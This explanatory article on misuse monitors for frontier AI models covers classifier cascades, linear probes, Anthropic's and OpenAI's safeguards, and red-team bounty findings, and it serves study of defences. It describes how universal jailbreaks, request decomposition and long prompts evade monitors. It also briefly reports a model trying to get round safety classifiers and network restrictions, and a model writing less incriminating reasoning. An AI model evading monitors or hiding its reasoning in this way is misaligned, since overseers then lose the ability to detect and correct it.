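# Misuse monitors and classifier safeguards for frontier AI models: what they catch and how sufficiency is argued

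## What misuse monitors and classifiers do, and what "sufficient" can mean

A misuse monitor is a system that reads an AI model's traffic, live or afterwards, to detect people using the model for harm. Most misuse monitors rely on classifiers. A classifier is a model, usually a smaller one, that scores how well a text fits a category, in this case harmful content, and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. Companies that offer frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, run these monitors because models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes comply anyway.

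Monitors and classifiers became much more important in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. The November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a research review that governments set up after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, describes these releases. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A company that deploys such a model broadly is in effect claiming that its safeguards are sufficient, and a test score alone does not justify that claim.

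### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a model about growing a respiratory virus in the laboratory. The question is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate work and harm, because either a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack might ask it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a fairly typical set of layers for handling such questions, though developers combine the parts differently.

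The first checks are on the account. Before the model answers, the company may already know whether it has verified the sender or their institution, and whether earlier traffic from the account raised concerns. OpenAI gives vetted biologists and security researchers wider access, and it sets the model to refuse more readily for accounts it considers risky. Account checks cannot show what a sender intends, and they fail when someone takes over a trusted account. If the customer is an app with thousands of its own users, the company can single out one of them only if the app attaches a user identifier to its traffic.

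The request then reaches the model, which developers have trained to refuse certain kinds of help. The model can use the whole conversation to decide whether to refuse. But the attacker is also writing directly to the model and can try a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to give what its safeguards should block. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same cases.

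An input classifier scores the request, and an output classifier scores the answer as the model produces it. An exchange classifier scores the answer together with the request, which helps when an answer looks innocent without its question. A linear probe, which needs the least compute, instead reads the protected model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. OpenAI runs classifiers on Astra's activations in higher-risk settings. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI also uses a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and only suspicious cases go on to one that needs more. A fast classifier checks every conversation only for whether the topic is sensitive, and passes the hits to a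 slower reasoning model that can block the response.

All of these act while the user waits. Offline monitoring analyzes stored traffic after the model has answered, so it cannot block the answer, but it can compare many conversations. This helps against decomposition, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

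Human reviewers handle the fewest cases but have the most context for each. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may escalate it to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. The company can then add monitoring, tighten the blocking, restrict access to sensitive capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" because a criminal and a defender testing a network can behave the same way. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that enforcement can hinder useful safety research, and that some forms of misuse remain hard to detect even when a company monitors how people use its model.

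### Which misuse, and whose

The strongest of these safeguards cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. The companies' published safety frameworks concentrate on the same areas and on AI systems that act autonomously. Companies mostly handle fraud, abuse imagery and influence operations through ordinary content moderation: trained refusals, general filters and usage policies. Bengio and colleagues note that only a minority of the frameworks cover child sexual exploitation and that intimate imagery made without consent gets less emphasis.

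The division depends more on how large a single disaster could be than on the harm people already suffer. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual imagery, and these harms are well documented, although nobody has systematic data on how common they are. The division also depends on what models can do. Anthropic tested a version of Claude Opus 5 without the usual refusals and found that it was well below the level needed to run an influence campaign autonomously. A company with that result has less reason to build a dedicated monitor for influence campaigns.

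Companies also watch for harm caused by the model itself. OpenAI designed Astra's cyber safeguards to address both malicious users and harmful actions by the model that nobody authorised. To guard against the latter, it runs a misalignment monitor that inspects the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and actions, and can pause or end a conversation. Anthropic reports that monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company caught occasional attempts by the model to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions.

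Misuse monitors and misalignment monitors use similar machinery for different problems. A misuse monitor treats the user as the possible adversary, while a misalignment monitor often protects the user from an agent that has gone beyond its instructions. Misalignment monitors also depend on what the model writes down, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Success at one task is therefore poor evidence of success at the other. Sufficiency here concerns misuse by people.

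### Why most flags are false

A monitor's threshold is the score above which it acts. Its recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Take an invented example. A model handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, so it makes a mistake on only one harmless exchange in 2,000. It catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges and misses 10. It also flags 0.05% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 5,000. Precision is then

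90 / (90 + 5,000) ≈ 1.8%.

Roughly 55 of every 56 flags are on harmless exchanges. The monitor is 1,800 times as likely to flag a harmful exchange as a harmless one (90% versus 0.05%), but harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. With the same invented traffic, and invented rates for two other settings, the choice might look like this:

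| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 60% | 0.005% | 60 | about 500 | 10.7% |
| Medium | 90% | 0.05% | 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Low | 99% | 0.5% | 99 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |

The right setting depends on what happens after a flag. Blocking 5,000 answers in 10 million is a small nuisance on average, but it falls heavily on biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary questions look most like attacks. Banning 5,000 accounts on the same evidence would be indefensible. Reviewing all 5,000 flags by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than 400 hours.

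A cascade, in which a second classifier checks what the first one flags, eases the problem. Suppose the second classifier flags 95% of the harmful exchanges that reach it and only 2% of the harmless ones. About 85 harmful and 100 harmless exchanges remain flagged, and precision rises to about 46%. Recall falls slightly, because an exchange goes through if either stage clears it.

The example also assumes that the operator knows 100 exchanges were harmful, which no company knows about its real traffic. An operator can estimate the false positive rate by sampling traffic, since nearly all of it is harmless, but it can measure recall only on harmful cases that it has already found or written. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on a mixture of borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it has not seen in use. Recall on such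 a set need not match recall on future attacks. The flag rate, the share of all traffic that a monitor flags, is easier to obtain, and Anthropic has published production figures for its weapons classifiers. But in the example, the flag rate would be about 0.05% whether the monitor caught 90 harmful exchanges or none, so it helps to estimate the burden on users but gives almost no information about the harm prevented.

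### How well the layers hold

Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but note that filters require extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks. Overall, they judge that safeguards have improved but do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in every context. Users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

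The most quoted figure, from the November 2025 update, is that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers reported the underlying data themselves. The data cover models released up to mid-2025 and concern prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to override its safeguards. Newer models do better, at least on their makers' tests. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are hidden in material from third parties, up from 96.23%. That figure is an average over single queries, while the update's figure is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so the two are not comparable, and neither measures how often people obtain help with weapons.

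Every layer misses some attacks, so developers stack several, a strategy called defence in depth. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss one in a thousand if they failed independently. If the same 10% gets past all three, the stack is no better than one layer. The update by Bengio and colleagues cites research in which attacks tailored to each layer got through several layers of safeguards. Layering surely helps against a careless user, but its benefit against a patient one depends on how different the layers are, which can't be worked out by multiplying their separate miss rates.

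The update also mentions evidence that defeating safeguards is becoming easier relative to building them. That evidence comes from tampering with a model's training data and from further training of finished models, so it has little bearing on a closed model behind a monitor, where the attacker can only send requests.

### Three meanings of "sufficient"

When a company calls its safeguards sufficient, it can mean any of three things:

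- The safeguards pass a test.
- The safeguards make misuse slow or costly.
- The risk that remains is acceptable.

People slide from one to the next as though each followed from the last. Each step in fact needs premises of its own.

Passing a test shows that particular attacks failed against a particular configuration. OpenAI uses both static tests, in which the attacks are fixed in advance, and adaptive tests, in which the attackers adjust to the defence. Its static jailbreak test uses prompts that attacker models generated to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models score poorly partly because of how OpenAI built the test. In its adaptive test, the model succeeds only if it resists every attempt within the attacker's budget, which is much closer to what a determined person would do. Both tests cover the model without the production classifiers. To infer from any such result how hard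 a real attack would be, one must also establish that the test covered the system the public will use, that the testers were at least as skilled and persistent as real attackers, and that no neglected product or account type offers an easier way in. Failing to find a vulnerability does little to support these premises. Bengio and colleagues point out that an absence of identified risks does not mean the risks are low, especially when red teams, the people or programs that try to defeat a safeguard, have limited access or resources.

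OpenAI claims only that refusals, blocks and bans create "meaningful friction" for biological misuse. It worries less about a single answer slipping past one layer because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. This reasoning holds if each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If a project needed 20 forbidden answers and each had an independent 10% chance of getting through, the attacker would almost certainly fail and would trigger alerts along the way. A universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, removes that independence, because an attacker who finds one can keep getting answers until someone notices. OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. Friction also protects less where one answer can cause most of the harm,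 as a working exploit might.

Even a well-supported figure for cost leaves the remaining risk open. A hundred hours of work will stop a bored amateur and barely delay a state. A crude sum shows what is missing:

expected harm = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × uplift × damage.

Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. Here it means the added chance that an attack succeeds. Safeguard tests measure only one of the four factors. If better classifiers cut an attacker's chance of getting past them from 50% to 5%, expected harm falls tenfold. If the next model gives ten times the uplift behind the same classifiers, expected harm returns to its original level even though the test score is unchanged. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that the risk in a given deployment is acceptably low, are one attempt to account for all the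 factors together.

Someone must also decide how much expected harm is acceptable given the model's benefits to medicine or network defence, and no measurement can settle that. Most frontier safety frameworks do not use explicit numerical risk limits like those in aviation or nuclear power. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that there was no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. OpenAI's leadership judged Astra's safeguards "sufficient" for public launch based on an internal report and the recommendation of the company's own Safety Advisory Group. The public summary of that report reasonably omits details that might help attackers, but this means outsiders must take much of the judgement on trust.

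## Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological and nuclear requests

Anthropic uses what it calls Constitutional Classifiers to screen traffic to its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its researchers published papers on two generations of the system, in January 2025 and January 2026. Both papers report how much effort paid red teamers spent and how many successful attacks they found. Readers can use these figures to check how well the evidence supports the claim that the newest system is the most robust of those tested.

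### The first generation

The "constitution" in the name is a written list of what the classifiers should block and what they should let through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) prints the list for chemical weapons. The harmful side covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless side is much longer and includes high-school chemistry, common medicines, soap-making and wastewater treatment. Without the harmless side, the classifiers would block too many ordinary chemistry questions.

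Anthropic then used the list to generate training data. A version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse wrote requests for every category and answered them, and a second model removed any refusals. The researchers made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model generate new attacks, and they added harmless conversations from contractors. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the list and generate new data, which is much faster than collecting examples by hand.

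Anthropic trained an input classifier and an output classifier on this data. After every token (a word or piece of a word) of Claude's answer, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. The cutoff can come after the user has seen the harmful part, which happened in 1.17% of cases in an automated test with about 10,000 attacks.

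The main results come from two versions of the classifiers. The first was a prototype, which Anthropic tested through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy.

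The second version covered only chemical weapons and was designed to be practical to use. In tests with thousands of automated attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The paper's abstract mentions the low refusal rate alongside the 3,000 hours of red teaming, but the two results come from different systems.

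People beat a version of the system soon afterwards. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page that accompanied the paper, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a protected model answer eight chemical-weapons questions. Over a week, 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got through all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one did so with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two respects: participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer counted, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

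Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate what their bounty result would mean for a real weapons project. They imagine a project with 50 steps, each of which an attacker completes 95% of the time with an unprotected model's help. Using their best red teamer as a guide, they assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one, good enough for a 50% chance of success, the other 40%. The average success rate per step is then 77%. Over 50 steps the difference compounds:

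0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7%, but 0.77⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0002%.

In the paper's simulation, the median reduction is about five orders of magnitude. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative. It assumes independent steps, and an attacker with a universal jailbreak is back at 7.7%. If even one attacker in a thousand has one, the average reduction across all attackers can't be much more than a thousandfold, however well the classifiers work against everyone else. The existence and spread of universal jailbreaks therefore matter far more than the classifiers' average block rate.

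### Reading the answer with its request

Some answers look harmless without the request that prompted them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two separate classifiers with one exchange classifier, which scores the request alone and then keeps scoring, in batches of tokens, as the answer grows. It needed no special training, because the existing type of input classifier worked well when given both sides of the conversation. The safeguards used 50% more computing, because a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 now had to read every answer, which a smaller model had done before.

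The attacks that prompted this change also made the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier this way therefore gains less than one who gets the model's normal answers. The researchers did not rely on this loss of accuracy, because it varied so much between attacks that someone could probably find one with a smaller loss.

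### Saving computation with a cascade

The next system was a cascade. Its first stage was a classifier about a third the size and cost of the second, which Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage screened all traffic and passed about 10% to the second. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but does not annoy a user, so Anthropic could set the threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of its internal red-teaming examples.

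If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs about

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units.

The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. The safeguards used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from updating the large classifier, which alone used three times less compute, leaving a factor of roughly 1.8 for adding a first stage. To save much more, Anthropic had to make the first stage use almost no compute.

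### How the linear probe works

A linear probe does this by reusing the activations that Claude computes anyway. Every layer of the network produces a list of them for each token, and the probe multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is a logit, a score that runs from very negative (surely harmless) to very positive (surely harmful) and that the sigmoid function σ converts to a probability. At position t in the conversation,

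z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b,

where ψ(t) contains the activations from all the layers, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. To illustrate the cost, Cunningham and colleagues work through an example with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running even the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

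A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so in training the probe averages its logits over a sliding window of M tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−M+1)] / M.

The researchers found that a window of about 16 tokens worked best. In live use, they replace the window with an exponential moving average, which has a similar effect but stores only one number.

Training is harder than it looks because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to judge an answer that is still in progress. Take two exchanges that begin with the same innocent paragraph. One stays innocent and the other turns into weapons advice. An ordinary loss function, which penalises every position for disagreeing with the exchange's label, would pull the score for that shared paragraph towards 50%, although there is nothing wrong with it. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the positions:

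L = Σ w(t) × BCE(y, σ(z̄(t))), with w(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ).

Here y is the exchange's label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The sums run over all positions with a full window behind them. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

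In an invented example, a harmful exchange has 90 positions of innocent opening, which the probe scores at −4 (about a 2% probability of harm), and 10 harmful positions, which it scores at +4 (about 98%). With equal weights, the loss would be about 3.6 even though these are the desired scores, because the whole exchange is labelled harmful and the 90 low scores count as serious errors. With the softmax weights, each harmful position counts nearly 3,000 times as much as each opening position. The opening then has about 0.3% of the total weight and the loss drops to about 0.03, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

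The same weighting heavily penalizes false alarms. If one position in a harmless exchange of 100 positions scores +4 and the rest score −4, that position gets 97% of the weight, and the loss rises from about 0.06 under equal weights to 3.9. This suits live blocking, where one high score is enough to cut off an answer.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the best probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless science questions. It also made different mistakes from the separate classifiers, whose errors resembled each other's more closely. The final system takes advantage of this. The probe watches every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides on a combined score:

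z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −3, for instance, the combined score is −0.25, so a strong classifier score for "harmless" can outweigh a weaker probe score for "harmful". When Cunningham and colleagues compared such combinations, they chose the weights using the same data they used to measure success, which tends to make results look better than they should. The bias is probably small, since equal weights did nearly as well.

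### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind also uses probes in production. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash and not its answer. The probes had the most trouble with very long prompts, some close to a million tokens. A simple linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage barely changes the result. The researchers' preferred probe takes averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest one.

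| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Model-rewritten attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe with a simple average | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 11.4% | 6.18% |
| Preferred probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 6.7% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 14.1% | 2.04% |

To compute the weighted error in the last column, Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on unrelated harmless traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This is sensible for a product in which attacks are rare, but it means that a monitor can have a weighted error of 2.64% while missing more than 40% of the attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models they tried, but in their main results table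 Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have lower weighted errors than every probe.

Kramár and colleagues' findings on cost agree with Anthropic's. A cascade that consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe was unsure had a slightly lower error than Flash alone, though the error bars overlap widely, and it cost about a fiftieth as much. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The researchers say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

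None of these error rates applies directly to Anthropic's probe, which covers a different subject, processes answers as well as requests, and was trained with a different loss function. The problem with long prompts may still be relevant. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of probes could not have revealed it, because they cut the test conversations to 20,000 tokens.

### What the red teamers found

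The strongest evidence for Anthropic's final system comes from attempts to defeat it. Cunningham and colleagues ran bounties on four systems, including their rebuild of the first-generation system. Participants had to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a rubric of key points taken from an unprotected model's answers. An answer counted if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score. The researchers call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions.

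| System | Protected model | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Production refusals |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First generation, rebuilt | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
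| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the rebuilt first-generation system worked on all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours. One attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, after 100 hours. High-risk attacks on the cascade took an average of 33 hours. Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours and did not work on all eight questions.

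Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final system was the most robust of the four. It had the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. The final system received 22% of the queries that went to it and the first-generation system combined. If the two were equally robust, each of the 14 vulnerabilities found in them would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the final system, and at most one would turn up there by luck about 15% of the time.

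The evidence that the final system is better than the cascade is weaker still. At the cascade's rate, red teamers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and they found one in the final system. By the same calculation, if the two systems were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur about half the time.

There is somewhat better evidence for a more modest claim, that reading the request and answer together helps. The three newer systems all do this, and they had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first generation. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favor of the newer systems about 4.5% of the time. The systems were grouped this way after the results were known, though, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests.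 A longer bounty on the final system would have made the comparison much more informative. If red teamers had sent it 695,000 queries and kept finding vulnerabilities at the same rate, they would have found three or four, and the gap from the first generation's 13 would have been unlikely to be luck.

All these calculations wrongly treat queries as independent. One skilled person may send thousands of variations on an idea and then report several related attacks, so the real uncertainty is larger. Queries also vary in how much effort they take. The red teamers sent the final system about 114 queries per hour, or nearly two a minute, and many of those can't have involved much thought.

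The paper also reports that the final system had the longest minimum time to find a vulnerability. This adds little, because the minimum for a system with only one discovered vulnerability is the time that one took, while the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quick even if the typical one is slow.

The protected models also differed between bounties, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifier matters much more than the model behind it. Before testing the cascade, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and rubrics for practice, and raised the top reward to $35,000. They also paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones. Better preparation and bigger prizes should have made the later systems look worse, so the true improvement could be larger than the table shows. Lower pay for partial successes might have had the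 opposite effect by discouraging people from reporting them. There are too few vulnerabilities to separate these effects.

The grading adds some uncertainty. In the first bounty, Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the rubrics rather than the classifiers, and that many of the answers were less useful than their scores implied. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used grading methods on answers that people had labelled, and reports that an attack's apparent strength can depend substantially on the grader. The comparison did not cover Anthropic's rubrics, but it is a good reason not to compare these counts with those from other companies' tests.

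### Refusals and cost

The compute savings are much easier to establish than the gains in robustness. The final system uses about 3.5% as much compute as the rebuilt first generation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The same summary describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline for that drop is the 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals in the 2025 paper, which was measured for a chemical-weapons classifier on a sample of 5,000 conversations and which Anthropic said was not statistically significant. The rebuilt first generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, and refusals fell by about a third from that figure. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less than 0.05%, so Anthropic's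 last step greatly reduced computation but slightly increased refusals.

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic to see what it would flag. Anthropic calls this a refusal rate on harmless queries, but it is strictly the flag rate on all traffic. The two are probably close because nearly all traffic is harmless, though the paper does not report how many of the flagged exchanges were real attempts at misuse. It also gives only an average over all users, and the rate is presumably higher for biologists and chemists.

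### Universal jailbreaks outside the bounty

Participants in the bounty sent the cascade 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers working outside the programme did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's participants were evidently a poor stand-in for the most capable attackers. The final system's bounty also produced no universal jailbreak, but it was smaller, so its result is even weaker evidence of robustness.

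Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a similar experience with the American and British government institutes that test AI models. Their testers developed a universal jailbreak that escaped Anthropic's standard detection methods, and Anthropic changed its safeguards more deeply instead of only patching that one attack. This is a good argument for giving skilled outsiders access before release, and it also shows how much the results depend on who does the testing.

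In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that the final system had "no universal jailbreak yet discovered". But in May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported that one attack method evaded Anthropic's latest deployed biology classifier in 92–100% of cases on three Claude models, while reducing the models' capability by less than 5%. The test used only 25 harmful prompts, so the percentages are rough, but sampling error could not plausibly make a low success rate look this high.

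This result is consistent with the bounty's count of one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. The bounty measured how often people discovered a serious attack, while the later study measured how well a known attack worked. An attack could be hard to find but easy to use once known. The small loss of capability is more worrying, because attackers who got past the older classifiers often received much worse answers.

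The May study scored exchanges with the classifier alone, so it does not show whether Anthropic's offline monitoring would have noticed an account that used the method repeatedly, or how soon the company could have retrained its classifiers. Detection and retraining determine how long a universal jailbreak stays useful. In a report on the safeguards it requires for models with this level of weapons risk, Anthropic acknowledges that their effectiveness may change over time and says it will keep monitoring whether they are sufficient.

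## OpenAI's layered monitoring for biology and cyber

OpenAI relies heavily on catching people who get past its first defences. In July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. As a precaution, it treated the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level in its Preparedness Framework that requires safeguards. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI expected that an attacker would need weeks or months of persistent questioning to do serious damage. It accepted the risk of a universal jailbreak because one would be hard to find, people who looked for one might get banned, and OpenAI expected to find and fix any that became public.

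### The two-tier biology monitor

ChatGPT agent had a cascade like Astra's. Its fast classifier checked only for biology, and its reasoning model sorted the response using a written taxonomy. "Biological weaponization" covers help unlikely to have any legitimate use. "High risk dual use" covers help that would meaningfully advance work on a self-replicating biological agent, including work a vaccine developer might need. "Low risk dual use" covers general explanations, which OpenAI allows. The monitor ran on all of ChatGPT agent's traffic and checked the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final output. GPT-5 had the same two-tier design because OpenAI decided to treat the model's reasoning version as High capability too.

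Both stages of Anthropic's cascade check for harm, whereas OpenAI's first tier has the easier task of checking the subject of a conversation. An attacker must therefore disguise the subject as well as the purpose to evade it. However, harmless biology questions, including all students' homework, also go to the slower model.

OpenAI published these results for ChatGPT agent:

| Layer | What OpenAI tested it on | Result |
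|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | Prompts from red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety | 87.9% safe responses |
| The model's own training | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% safe responses |
| Topic classifier | Exchanges resembling real traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision |
| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases that biology experts labelled | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision |

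The 96% is the share of biology content, dangerous or not, that the classifier recognises. OpenAI set the threshold to get at least 95%, so the figure mostly reflects that choice. The 83.8% is more relevant. Its test set contained borderline dual-use cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so the monitor would probably do better on plainly worded requests. Its performance on new attacks is harder to predict, because OpenAI already knew about the jailbreaks in the test. About a third of the monitor's flags on this set were wrong, which OpenAI accepted in exchange for higher recall.

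As in any cascade, an exchange escapes if either tier misses it. If the classifier missed 4% of dangerous exchanges and the reasoning model missed 16.2% of the rest, the whole monitor would catch

0.96 × 0.838 ≈ 80%.

This calculation assumes that the classifier misses dangerous biology as often as ordinary biology, but it might miss disguised requests much more often.

All these numbers are for the mid-2025 system. OpenAI tests Astra's misuse monitor on a different mix of cases, so a higher score would not by itself show that the monitor had improved.

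### From a flag to a ban

When the reasoning model finds disallowed content, the system blocks the response. OpenAI acknowledged that a user might still glimpse such content in a summary of the model's reasoning or in the display of the agent's steps, but thought that what they saw would rarely be detailed enough to be dangerous.

Automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, also scan conversations to find accounts to ban. OpenAI acts against people who use several accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police. A separate team fixes new jailbreaks, which it learns about from social media, production traffic and a bug bounty for invited and approved researchers.

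OpenAI claims that if the model gives harmful help and the monitor fails to block it, the company will still detect the misuse before it leads to severe harm. Weapons projects take a long time, which gives the company more chances to detect them. Suppose, for illustration, that account review has a 5% chance of detecting an attacker on any given day. The chance of detection is then 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79% after 30 days of use and about 95% after 60. But this calculation assumes that each day's chance is independent of the others. If the attacker's method makes the conversations look harmless to the reviewing system, more days of use don't make detection more likely.

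OpenAI tested its enforcement process by running two days of red-team traffic through it. The process queued every red teamer active on those days for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is good evidence that the process catches people who probe hard and often, but much weaker evidence that it would catch someone who asks one careful question a week amid ordinary work. OpenAI gave no figure for how many innocent users the process would ban.

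### Vetted access to cyber help

GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, was the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Six months later Astra reached Critical, the level above. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI announced that it would allow advanced cyber work first for a group of testers and then for more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of a programme that gives vetted users looser safeguards. In 2025 it had planned a similar arrangement for biology, in which vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences would get detailed answers to dual-use questions but the system would still block help with weaponisation.

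Identity checks can help where reading the request cannot. By Bayes' rule,

odds of misuse after reading = odds before reading × (chance that an attacker writes this ÷ chance that a defender writes this).

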